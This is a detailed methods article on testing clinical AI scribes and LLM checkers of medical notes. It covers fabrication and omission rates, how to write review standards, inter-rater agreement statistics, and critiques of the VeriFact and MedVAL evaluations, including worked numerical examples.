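Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors by sentence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Several of them work at Tortus AI, another vendor, and they submitted the paper in August 2024, so the models that wrote the notes are now well out of date. Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 note sentences and found fabrications in 1.47% of them, and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

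Those percentages are far below 31.3%, but they are rates per sentence, and a note has many sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, about 36% of notes will contain at least one. Fabrications may cluster in a few bad notes, which would lower that share. The two rates can't be added together, because one is a share of the sentences in the note and the other is a share of the sentences in the transcript.

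Other studies report what proportion of errors were omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), trainee doctors read scripted visits to two commercial AI scribes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's 66 errors and 54% of the other's 61. The share was 76.3% when Anderson and colleagues tested five platforms on 14 simulated visits, and 86.3% when Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

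The pilot by Taylor and colleagues, run in July and August 2024, instead counted the notes that contained errors. Medical Economics (2026) reported that 18% of notes had omissions and 11.5% had fabrications.

| Study | What the percentage or number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified error | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with a verified omission | 15.4% |
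| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an omission | 18% |
| Bergman and colleagues | Notes with any error | 24.4% (automated) or 6.2% (clinicians) |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Fabrications, apparently per claim | 35.2% or 9.1% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a fabrication | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences with an omission | 3.45% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Errors per note element | 26.3% |
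| Kernberg and colleagues | Errors per case | 23.6 |
| Biro and colleagues, Anderson, Kernberg | Omissions as a share of all errors | 54% to 86% |
| Fox and colleagues | Omissions as a share of all findings | 23.1% |

The percentage of errors that are omissions does not show how common omissions are. If a scribe makes two errors in a hundred notes and both are omissions, then omissions make up 100% of its errors. The percentage also falls if reviewers find more errors of other kinds, even when the number of omissions stays the same.

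The 23.1% in the scribe census mostly reflects the panel, which verified suspected omissions at a quarter of the rate for suspected fabrications, so it is weak evidence that omissions are uncommon. The census and Taylor's pilot are close when compared by the share of notes affected, at 15.4% and 18%. This may be partly a coincidence, because the products, reviewers and standards all differed.

### Writing a review standard

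A review standard can fit on two or three pages. It should first define the unit that raters label, which depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. If the checker will be used to select notes for a clinician to reread, raters should label each note. If it will be used to flag particular errors, they should label each statement for fabrications and wrong details, and use a separate list of facts from the source to identify omissions. Findings that a single correction would fix should count as one error. The report should include plain counts, such as 177 of 565 notes.

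Fox and colleagues grade the severity of errors on three levels. A critical error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. They graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, 140 as supporting and one as peripheral, but the British general practitioners surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* rated most scribe errors as insignificant to moderate. These results are compatible because the census had filtered out most minor errors before grading. The general practitioners were describing the errors they noticed in their own work.

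The cut-off for a serious error can greatly change the headline success rate. Medical Economics reports that 94.7% of notes in Taylor's pilot had no significant errors, though 18% had an omission. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor whose published 90.2% success rate at capturing information counted only major or critical omissions as failures. Test results should therefore include the errors at each level of severity as well as the total.

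The severity levels also need examples, because graders apply the same words differently. When the two clinicians in the census regraded samples of the findings, they agreed with the original grade on 25 of 32 and were never more than one level away. But all four of the physician author's changes raised the severity, while all three of the independent clinician's lowered it. A test with only one grader would reflect that person's tendency to grade high or low.

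A workable rule for inferences is that the note may reword the source but may not add a finding, a decision or a degree of certainty that the source lacks. Readers may disagree about whether naming a diagnosis that the clinician only implied is an error, so testers can label such diagnoses separately and calculate the error rate with and without them.

The standard also needs a rule for facts that are missing from their usual place but appear elsewhere in the note. In a sample of 40 suspected omissions that the panel in the census had rejected, a model classified 10 as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere. Other published schemes count such a fact as missing from the section where it belongs. Both choices are defensible, but the difference matters clinically, because a doctor about to prescribe will look at the allergy list and may never read the paragraph of history that mentions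 a penicillin allergy. Labelling these cases "misplaced", with a severity grade, keeps them visible without claiming that the fact is absent.

Some cases will remain unclear. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a project that turned discharge summaries into structured data, gave its reviewers an "ambiguous" label for source text that could support either verdict, such as shorthand with several valid readings. It counted "ambiguous" as "approve" when calculating agreement. Other testers might exclude those items instead, but they should decide before seeing the results. They also need a rule for mistakes in the transcript. A buyer who wants to know whether the whole product is safe should count these as errors, while a developer testing only the note-writing model may want to exclude them.

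Raters will probably learn more from examples than from definitions, so the table shows some possible rulings. The penicillin case is invented, and the others come from the consultations described above.

| Source | Note | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Pain "after I eat" | Postprandial pain | Sound, same meaning |
| Patient takes Zestril | Patient takes lisinopril | Sound, same drug |
| Doctor orders an ulcer test but names no diagnosis | Peptic ulcer disease | Implied diagnosis, reported separately |
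| Nobody mentions a referral | Consider specialist referral | Fabrication, supporting |
| ECG still to arrange | ECG performed today | Plan recorded as done, critical |
| Answer about allergies is inaudible | Aspirin allergy | Fabrication, critical |
| Patient reports a penicillin allergy | Allergy appears in the history, but the allergy list is blank | Misplaced, critical |

Before the test, two or three clinicians should try the draft standard on about a dozen notes that the test will not use. Where they disagree, the standard needs a clearer rule or another example. Once those changes are made, the standard should stay fixed, and the clinicians and the checker should use the same version. Otherwise, the checker's results might differ from the clinicians' only because they were given different instructions.

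Testers should also store every individual verdict with its reason. Fox and colleagues kept each model's verdicts separately, so they could work out what either model would have flagged alone without rerunning the review. With an automated checker, a second run under a stricter or more lenient instruction takes little extra work, and publishing both results shows buyers how much the rate depends on the standard.

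## Measuring how far clinicians agree, and comparing the checker fairly

Once testers have fixed a review standard, several clinicians can apply it to the same texts, and their agreement with each other gives a human benchmark for the checker. The results for VeriFact, a checker for hospital-course summaries, show how easily this benchmark can mislead. In the *VeriFact* preprint, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) reported that the checker agreed with a consensus of clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. They took this to suggest that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician. The later version in NEJM AI raised the first figure to 93.2%. Percentages below come from the preprint unless noted.

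### How VeriFact checks a summary

VeriFact can check a summary's sentences whole, or a language model can first rewrite the summary as atomic claims, which are short sentences that each assert one thing. In the study, a six-sentence summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct became 30 atomic claims, such as "The patient presented with vomiting."

VeriFact breaks up the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results as facts in a searchable database. For each statement it retrieves the facts that seem most relevant, up to 50 of them. A language model then compares the statement with those facts, gives it one of three labels and explains why:

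- Supported means that the record fully supports the statement.
- Not Supported means that the record contradicts the statement or supports only part of it.
- Not Addressed means that the record does not mention it.

According to the summary in the bile-duct case, the man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact labelled this Not Supported because the nursing notes recorded that the tube was for procedures. It labelled the vomiting Not Addressed because none of the retrieved facts mentioned it. But it labelled a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) Not Supported, giving the same explanation as for the vomiting. The two negative labels are evidently hard to apply consistently, which affects the results discussed later.

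In one configuration, retrieving 50 facts instead of five raised VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus on atomic claims from 70.9% to 88.8%. The order of the facts made little difference on average but could change an individual verdict. For example, one statement attributed a patient's confusion to taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact labelled it Not Supported when seven facts were sorted by relevance, because the doctors suspected an infection, but Supported when the same facts were in date order.

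The judge in the preprint was Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that newer models have since surpassed. The same model wrote the AI summaries, so it may miss its own errors when judging them, which is also a concern with the perioperative judge. For the NEJM AI version, the team also tested judges from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, according to the notes to the latest release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

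### Three clinicians for every statement

The test set covers 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient has two hospital-course summaries, one by the original clinician and one by the language model. The team split every summary into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims. This gave 13,290 statements in the preprint and 13,070 in the NEJM AI version and the released dataset.

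Twenty-five clinicians, all of them study authors, did the first round of labelling, which took 1,618 hours in total. Each labelled every statement for 12 patients, so three clinicians judged each statement. They saw one statement at a time, could search the patient's notes, and did not know whether a person or a model had written the summary.

The majority label became the reference standard. The three clinicians each chose a different label for 478 statements, which two other clinicians then labelled independently. If these two also disagreed, they discussed the statement with a third clinician until they reached a consensus. This settled the three-way splits with some care, but two-to-one votes stood without discussion. Chung and colleagues describe the result as the judgement of an average clinician, which is fair. The reference standard can therefore be wrong wherever two of the three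 clinicians made the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two clinicians, A and B, label 100 statements.

| | B: Supported | B: Not Supported |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Supported** | 89 | 5 |
| **A: Not Supported** | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 statements. But each labels 94 statements Supported, so they would agree on about 89 even if they assigned their labels at random.

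Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. The value of e is the sum, over all labels, of A's share of the label times B's share. Here e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, so κ = (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11, which is close to zero despite the 90% agreement.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement, e, differently. Here e is the sum of π × (1 − π) over all labels, divided by K − 1, where π is a label's average share across the raters and K is the number of labels. In this example, e = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and AC1 is 0.89.

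Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement and can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels. The formula is α = 1 − D / E, where D is the observed disagreement (here 0.1) and E is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. With 188 Supported labels and 12 Not Supported ones, E = 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.1134, so alpha is 0.12.

If the clinicians had agreed on 45 statements of each kind and split on ten, all three measures would have been 0.80. The measures diverge only when one label dominates, because kappa and alpha then treat nearly all agreement as luck, while AC1 treats hardly any as luck. Neither approach is wrong. AC1 is high because A and B rarely disagree, and kappa is low because they barely agree on which statements are faulty. Of the 11 statements that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only one. This lack of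 agreement on faults matters more for a checker meant to find them.

Real results show the same pattern. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) used open-weight models as judges to look for errors in German letters to cancer patients. The typical AC1 between a judge and the experts was high, at about 0.84, but the share of clinically harmful content that the judges caught ranged from 13% for one setup of MedGemma 27B to 90% for one setup of Qwen3-235B. The setup that caught the most had the lowest AC1, 0.52, so a buyer who chose by AC1 would have rejected it.

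Chung and colleagues chose percent agreement as their main measure and AC1 as their second, because AC1 is less sensitive to uneven labels. Their clinicians' AC1 was 0.88 on atomic claims from the AI summaries. As the example shows, clinicians can reach an AC1 that high while agreeing very little about which statements are unsupported.

### What the 88.5% measures

The headline comparison has two mismatches. The simpler one is that VeriFact's 92.7% is for sentences, while the 88.5% agreement among clinicians is for atomic claims. Using the same unit for both widens VeriFact's lead to eight points on sentences (92.7% against 84.7%) and nearly removes it on atomic claims (88.8% against 88.5%). The 88.5% is an average over pairs of clinicians, not the best pair's score, on the kind of statement where they agreed most.

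The more serious mismatch, which also affected SourceCheckup, is that VeriFact's figure measures agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement between two individuals. The preprint does not report how often an individual clinician matched the consensus, but the average can be worked out.

Consider 100 invented statements with the following labels.

| Labels from three clinicians | Statements |
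|---|---|
| All Supported | 82 |
| Two Supported, one Not Supported | 15 |
| One Supported, two Not Supported | 2 |
| All Not Supported | 1 |

On the 83 unanimous statements, every pair of clinicians agrees. On the 17 split statements, only one of the three pairs does. Pairwise agreement is therefore 83 + 17 × 1/3, or 88.7%. Comparing each clinician with the majority gives a higher figure for the same judgments, because all three match the majority on the unanimous statements and two of the three match it on the split ones. That agreement is 83 + 17 × 2/3, or 94.3%.

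If three raters never choose three different labels and have a pairwise agreement of p, their average agreement with the majority is (1 + p) / 2. The table shows the result of this formula for VeriFact's test set.

| Statements | Clinicians with each other | Average clinician with the majority (calculated) | VeriFact's best with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries, atomic claims | 88.5% | 94.3% | 88.8% |
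| AI summaries, sentences | 84.7% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Clinicians' summaries, atomic claims | 73.3% | 86.7% | 64.9% |
| Clinicians' summaries, sentences | 66.6% | 83.3% | 66.8% |

The calculated figures are slightly too high because of the 478 three-way splits. On each of those statements, exactly one of the three clinicians matches the final label, whichever label it is, which lowers the average across the whole dataset by about 0.6 points.

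By this comparison, VeriFact matched the average clinician on sentences from AI summaries but was more than five points behind on atomic claims. VeriFact's figures may also be slightly too high, because Chung and colleagues tried 72 configurations and reported the best one for each kind of statement, using the same labels to choose the configuration and to score it. The effect is probably small, since several other configurations came within a point of the best.

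The newer figure, 93.2%, doesn't change much. Pakull and colleagues and Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* both compare it with 88.5% without saying whether it refers to sentences or atomic claims. The matching figure for an average clinician is about 92.4% if it refers to sentences and about 94.3% if it refers to atomic claims. Either way, most of the apparent lead of nearly five points comes from comparing different quantities.

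### Leaving one clinician out

The calculated figures are unfair in the other direction, because each clinician helped to form the majority and VeriFact did not. When the vote is two to one, both clinicians on the winning side count as right, though either could have reversed the result by voting the other way.

The remedy is to leave out each clinician in turn. Where the other two agree, their label is the reference standard, and the testers score both the left-out clinician and the checker against it on the same statements. In the invented set, this gives 300 comparisons, three for each statement. The other two clinicians agree in 266 of them, and the left-out clinician matches their label in 249 of those 266, or 93.6%.

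The same calculation for VeriFact's test set gives the average clinician about 93.5% on atomic claims from AI summaries and 91.0% on sentences, or slightly more if there were many three-way splits. VeriFact's score depends on how many of its errors were on unanimous statements, because this method counts those three times and split ones only once. Its score could be anywhere from about 87% to 96% on atomic claims and from about 91% to 97% on sentences, so it probably did at least as well as the average clinician on sentences.

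Those ranges are wide only because they come from published averages. The released dataset includes every clinician's individual labels and VeriFact's verdicts, so a researcher with access could calculate the exact scores. A new test would benefit from having more than three clinicians label each text, because leaving one out of three leaves only two to set the reference standard.

### Summaries that clinicians wrote

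VeriFact did much worse on the original clinicians' summaries. On atomic claims, it matched the consensus 64.9% of the time, less often than the clinicians agreed with each other. The clinicians also found these summaries harder, and their AC1 on atomic claims fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

Much of this comes from gaps in the record. MIMIC-III contains intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, but it lacks the notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics that the clinicians had seen. The language model could use only the notes in the dataset, and VeriFact searched those same notes. VeriFact's good result on AI summaries therefore comes from a test in which it had the same information as the model that wrote them.

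Nearly a fifth of the sentences from clinicians' summaries (19.8%) were not proper claims, often because they were fragments or too vague to be true or false. Rewriting the text as atomic claims reduced this to 0.4%, though the rewriting can introduce errors. One AI summary listed several tests and several diseases that the tests had ruled out, and the model produced the claim that a heart scan showed no infection around the eyes.

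VeriFact also tended to answer Not Supported where the clinicians had chosen Not Addressed. When Chung and colleagues merged these two labels, its agreement on clinicians' summaries rose to 79.2% for atomic claims and 78.5% for sentences, but its agreement on the AI summaries barely changed. Merging is reasonable if a clinician would respond to either label only by rechecking the record. Otherwise the distinction can matter, because a contradiction usually needs correcting, whereas an unmentioned fact may be something the clinician has just learned and wants to add.

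This matters in ordinary use because clinicians edit drafts and add what they know. Chung and colleagues expect such editing to lower VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims from 88.8% towards 79.2%, but the first figure uses three labels and the second uses two. Agreement would fall from 89.3% to 79.2% if both figures used two labels, and from 88.8% to 64.9% if both used three.

They list other limits. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes that a later note corrects. A patient who is new to the hospital has few notes, so VeriFact would label much of an accurate summary Not Addressed. It also doesn't look for omissions. All the records came from one hospital, and other hospitals may document care differently.

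### Where the clinicians disagreed

Overall agreement mostly reflects agreement on the easy statements. Chung and colleagues calculated agreement separately for statements that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported. For atomic claims from AI summaries, agreement was 88.5% overall but 34.0% in this subset. For the other three kinds of statement, agreement in the subset was between 31% and 33%.

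Part of that fall comes from selecting only statements with at least one Not Supported label. This removes every statement that all three clinicians accepted, where most of the agreement was, and keeps every statement where only one clinician made a mistake. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are faulty and that three clinicians each label 95% of statements correctly, making their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of all statements. Among the statements that at least one of the three labels Not Supported, any two agree only 49% of the time, even though each clinician catches 95% of the faulty statements.

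We should therefore expect a low figure, but 34% is lower than this selection effect would produce if the clinicians were that accurate. If every statement in the group were a two-to-one split, agreement would be exactly one third. The group has 3,402 statements, including all 478 three-way splits, because a three-way split uses every label. Agreement on those is zero, so some unanimous statements must have brought the average back up to about a third. This implies that the three clinicians unanimously chose Not Supported for only about 200 to 250 statements, or less than 2% of the dataset.

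For the rest, Not Supported was either a minority view or the winner of a divided vote. Some of these disagreements are only about which negative label to use. Others could arise because one careful clinician found a real error that two missed, in which case the majority vote would overrule a correct flag.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained a small model, Med42-8B, on this dataset. About 8% of the statements they used for tuning were Not Supported. Of the model's more confident Not Supported verdicts, 29% were correct, and they caught 18% of the Not Supported statements. The tuning set came from only eight patients, and the model was far smaller than VeriFact's judge, so the figures are weak evidence about VeriFact itself. But they show that most of a model's flags can be false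 alarms even after training on thousands of clinician labels. Some of those false alarms may be statements that one of the three clinicians had also flagged.

Liu and colleagues describe "Not Supported" as an explicit contradiction, but the clinicians' instructions also included partial support in that category. Anyone who reuses a set of labels also needs the original review standard.

### A checker that always answers Supported

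The checker that passes everything is a useful comparison for VeriFact too. Its agreement with a randomly chosen clinician is the share of clinicians' labels that are Supported. Chung and colleagues show the label shares in a chart, but their published agreement and AC1 are enough to estimate the Supported share.

Rearranging the AC1 formula gives e = (p − AC1) / (1 − AC1). For atomic claims from AI summaries, p is 0.885 and AC1 is 0.88, so e is about 0.04, or up to about 0.08 if AC1 was rounded up from 0.875. With three labels, e can be 0.08 or less only if one label makes up at least about 91% of the total. Pairs of clinicians disagreed 11.5% of the time, and every disagreement includes at least one label other than Supported, so at least 5.75% of the labels are not Supported. Supported therefore makes up between about 91% and 94% of the labels.

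A checker that always answered Supported would thus agree with a clinician more often than another clinician would (88.5%). It would probably do even better against the consensus, because a majority vote removes most lone dissents. In the invented set, it matches the majority on 97 statements out of 100. On atomic claims, VeriFact's 88.8% is therefore probably lower than the score of a checker that doesn't read the record. For sentences, we can't tell whether VeriFact's 92.7% beats such a checker, because rounding means the share of labels that are Supported could be anywhere from about 85% to 92%.

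VeriFact is still the more useful of the two because some of its flags are right, but percent agreement cannot show that difference. The same published figures imply that the clinicians' Krippendorff's alpha on these atomic claims was at most about 0.3, compared with an AC1 of 0.88.

Chung and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity for each label, and a hospital deciding whether to use VeriFact would learn more from those than from the headline figure. A test report should also give the score of a checker that always answers "Supported" next to the real checker's score, which takes one line and no extra labelling.

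### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn leave-one-out comparison into a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, usually 50 to 100 items. For labels such as VeriFact's, the test works as follows.

1. Leave out one clinician, j. For each statement, calculate the share of the remaining clinicians whose label the checker matches, and the share whose label clinician j matches.
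2. Calculate F, the share of statements on which the checker does at least as well as clinician j, and H, the share on which clinician j does at least as well as the checker. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that human labelling costs more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether F is greater than H − ε. For each statement, let d be 1 if clinician j does better, −1 if the checker does better and 0 if they tie. The test statistic is t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of statements. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the checker over clinician j.
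5. Repeat this for every clinician, and correct the results for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
6. The checker passes if it wins against at least half of the clinicians.

To compare several checkers, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging F over all the clinicians. This average is the probability that a checker does at least as well as a clinician picked at random. They prove that a checker that always gives the majority label reaches the maximum of 1.

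Unlike the comparison of 92.7% with 88.5%, the test treats the clinician and the checker alike, and it gives a definite answer. Calderon and colleagues ran it on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the ten, though often only for some of the qualities being judged. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

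The allowance needs careful thought for clinical text. With ε at 0.2, a checker could do worse than a clinician on 15 statements in every 100, do better on none, and still pass if the test included enough statements. Calderon and colleagues reason that experts are expensive, so a somewhat weaker substitute may be worth having. That makes sense for labelling research data, but a hospital might reasonably set ε much lower when a missed error could stay in a patient's record.

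Uneven labels cause a bigger problem, because a checker that never flags anything can pass the test. In the invented set of 100 statements, suppose the 15 lone flags are spread evenly, so that each clinician made five. The checker that always answers Supported does better than the left-out clinician on that clinician's five lone flags, because the other two clinicians both chose Supported. The clinician does better only on the one statement that all three flagged, and the other 94 are ties. F is therefore 99% and H is 95%, and with ε at 0.2 the statistic is about −9.9. The result is the same whichever clinician is left out, so the checker beats all three and passes easily.

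Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for uneven labels. A simpler safeguard is to report the leave-one-out results separately for statements the other two clinicians accepted and statements they flagged.

| The other two clinicians chose | Comparisons | Left-out clinician matches | Always-Supported checker matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 261 | 246 (94%) | 261 (100%) |
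| Not Supported | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 (0%) |

The checker scores 98% and the clinician 94% when these rows are combined, but the separate rows show that the checker finds no faults at all. The clinician's 60% is based on just five comparisons from three statements, so a random sample of mostly sound statements can reveal little about the ability to find faults. A fair test of that ability needs many more faulty statements, which testers can get by labelling a much larger sample or by adding texts likely to contain errors.

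## Testing whether a checker is as good as one expert

A checker and a left-out clinician scored on the same texts will almost never get equal scores. Part of the gap is luck, because a different sample of texts would have given a different gap. A non-inferiority test determines whether the checker is close enough to the clinician after accounting for that luck. Two studies from Stanford have used one to support claims about checkers of clinical text, and they show how much the conclusion depends on the details of the test.

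### How the test works

1. Choose the reference standard. Several clinicians label each text, leaving out the one in the comparison.
2. Choose a measure, such as sensitivity or kappa, and calculate it in the same way for the checker and the clinician.
3. Fix the margin, which is the largest shortfall that would be acceptable. This has to happen before anyone sees the results.
4. Resample the texts. From a test set of 200, a computer draws 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some texts appear twice and others not at all. It recalculates the checker's score minus the clinician's, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. This method is called the bootstrap.
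5. Apply the decision rule. Find the value that 95% of the resampled differences exceed. If it is above minus the margin, the checker is non-inferior.

With a margin of five points, a checker that scores one point below the clinician passes if the lower confidence bound on the difference is −4 and fails if it is −7. The usual way to raise this bound is to test more texts. Suppose the checker and the clinician are equally accurate overall, but on 15% of texts one is right and the other wrong. The checker then needs to be tested on about 370 texts to have an 80% chance of passing. If the measure is sensitivity, all 370 texts must be faulty.

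### Why a non-significant difference proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small study rarely produces enough evidence to reject it, whether or not a difference exists.

Suppose a clinician and a checker each read the same 20 notes that each contain one error. The clinician catches 18 errors and the checker catches 14. The clinician catches five that the checker misses, and the checker catches one that the clinician misses. The exact test for paired results gives p = 0.22, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the checker misses six errors and the clinician misses two.

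A very large study, by contrast, can show that a checker is worse than a clinician, but by too little to matter. All the rows below are invented, and the first is the example above.

| Checker minus clinician, in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior with a margin of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (−42 to 2) | No | No |
| −2 (−3 to −1) | Yes, worse | Yes |
| 1 (−3 to 5) | No | Yes |
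| −8 (−12 to −4) | Yes, worse | No |

Some tests don't measure accuracy. For the perioperative judge, Collaco and colleagues report p = 0.11 from McNemar's test, which here compares the number of correct answers the judge flagged (50) with the number of incorrect answers it passed (35). They rightly describe this as no significant asymmetry. A judge that made 300 mistakes of each kind would have got p = 1, because the test only compares the two counts.

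### How MedVAL trains a checker

Aali and colleagues trained their checker with four risk levels using a method called MedVAL, which they published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. Training a model to grade text requires graded examples, and physicians' grades are expensive. MedVAL therefore uses language models to write deliberately faulty texts and to grade them. Aali and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for both tasks.

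For each input, such as the findings of a chest X-ray, the method starts with a clean output, which is an expert's version if there is one and otherwise the model's own. The model then writes a second version with instructions to degrade it by a randomly chosen amount, δ. The four possible amounts correspond to the four risk levels:

- 0 for no risk, with no clinically meaningful inconsistency
- about 1/3 for low risk, with subtle inconsistencies that are unlikely to influence decisions
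- about 2/3 for moderate risk, with inconsistencies that could plausibly affect decisions
- 1 for high risk, with errors that could lead to unsafe decisions.

GPT-4o then grades both versions on the same scale, without physicians. Because it may write a milder error than it was told to, or fail to notice its own error, a filter removes the pairs where the grades don't fit the instructions. If c is the grade for the clean version and f the grade for the degraded one, the consistency score is:

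M = 1 − [c² + (f − δ)² + (f − c − δ)²] / 6

The first square penalises a judge that finds fault with the clean version, and the second penalises one that misjudges the degraded version. The third compares the gap between the two grades with the intended gap. The three squares add up to at most six, so M runs from 0 to 1. The method keeps pairs with M of at least 0.9.

Suppose the instruction was to write a moderate-risk error (δ = 2/3) and the judge grades the clean version 0. If it grades the degraded version 1/3, one level too low, M is 0.96 and the pair stays in. If it grades the degraded version 0, M is 0.85 and the pair is removed. Because the filter allows a mistake of one level, it also keeps pairs where the judge completely misses a low-risk error, since M is again 0.96. The training labels are the judge's own grades, so the text with the missed error enters the training set as "no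 risk".

The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples. Aali and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on those examples, training the models further to reproduce the grades. Filtering helped some models much more than others. With GPT-4o as the teacher, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 33.4% to 42.9%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 51.1% to 52.7%.

### What training changed

The test set has 840 outputs that models wrote under the same four instructions. Twelve physicians graded them without knowing which ones had planted errors. They rated 36.7% of the outputs as no risk, 18.9% as low risk, 18.6% as moderate and 25.8% as high.

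The main measure is F1, which combines precision (how often a checker is right when it assigns a label) with recall (the share of texts deserving a label that receive it). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Aali and colleagues use four risk levels, so they calculate F1 for each level and average the results. Training raised this average from 36.7% to 51.0% across the five models, and the best score was 58.7%, for GPT-4o. When they merged the levels into safe (1 and 2) and unsafe (3 and 4), training raised average F1 from 66.2% to 82.8%.

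The paper's labels for sensitivity and specificity appear to be swapped in the safe/unsafe results. It defines sensitivity as the share of unsafe outputs that a model flags. For Llama-3.2-3B before training, it reports a sensitivity of 0.086, a specificity of 0.960 and an accuracy of 0.474. The physicians graded 44.4% of the outputs as unsafe, so those figures should give an accuracy of 0.572. They give 0.474 if 0.086 is the share of safe outputs passed and 0.960 is the share of unsafe outputs flagged. The other models' figures also fit this reading, which the table uses.

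| Model (before → after training) | Four-level F1 | Safe/unsafe F1 | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% → 42.9% | 15.3% → 80.9% | 96.0% → 56.0% | 8.6% → 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% → 46.5% | 68.8% → 80.4% | 65.1% → 78.6% | 67.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% → 52.7% | 80.0% → 82.3% | 64.3% → 75.2% | 85.8% → 83.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47.4% → 54.0% | 80.9% → 85.5% | 80.7% → 83.1% | 78.4% → 84.8% |
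| GPT-4o | 54.5% → 58.7% | 85.8% → 84.9% | 86.1% → 90.6% | 83.5% → 79.2% |

The paper reports that training raised GPT-4o's specificity from 0.861 to 0.906 and lowered its sensitivity from 0.835 to 0.792, which would mean that the trained model misses more unsafe text. If the two labels are swapped, it misses less unsafe text and raises more false alarms, which is probably the better tradeoff for a safety check.

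Most of the average gain in safe/unsafe F1 comes from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Without it, the average rises only from 78.9% to 83.3%. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B labeled nearly everything unsafe, and afterward it missed 44% of the unsafe outputs. Its F1 still rose fivefold because the score treats "safe" as the positive class. A checker that labeled every output safe would score 71.5%.

The improvement on four levels is more convincing because all five models improved. The strongest model improved least, and for the larger commercial models the changes at individual risk levels were not statistically significant.

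### The non-inferiority claim

Aali and colleagues also describe performance as "statistically non-inferior to a single human expert" (p < 0.001). One physician graded most of the 840 outputs alone, so this test uses the 90 that several physicians graded, 15 from each of the six kinds of text. The reference standard is the physicians' majority grade, and the "single expert" grade comes from one of those physicians, drawn at random. The non-inferiority margin is an F1 difference of 0.05, which Aali and colleagues consider clinically negligible. The test uses 10,000 bootstrap rounds.

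The model tested was GPT-4o. The methods section doesn't specify which version, but the abstract suggests it was the one trained with MedVAL. The claim therefore doesn't cover MedVAL-4B, the small model based on Qwen3-4B that the team released. Its four-level F1 was six points lower than the trained GPT-4o's.

The sampled expert helped to form the reference standard, which favours the expert and makes the test harder for GPT-4o to pass. The effect is strongest where there were only two physicians. *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for the test set, lists two for the medication answers and two for the visit notes, which together supply 30 of the 90 items. The sampled expert always matches the reference standard when the two physicians agree, but when they disagree there is no majority, and the paper gives no rule for breaking ties. The result of the test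 could depend on how ties are handled. Dropping them would give the expert a perfect score on the remaining two-physician items, while choosing one of the two grades at random would make the expert wrong on about half of the ties.

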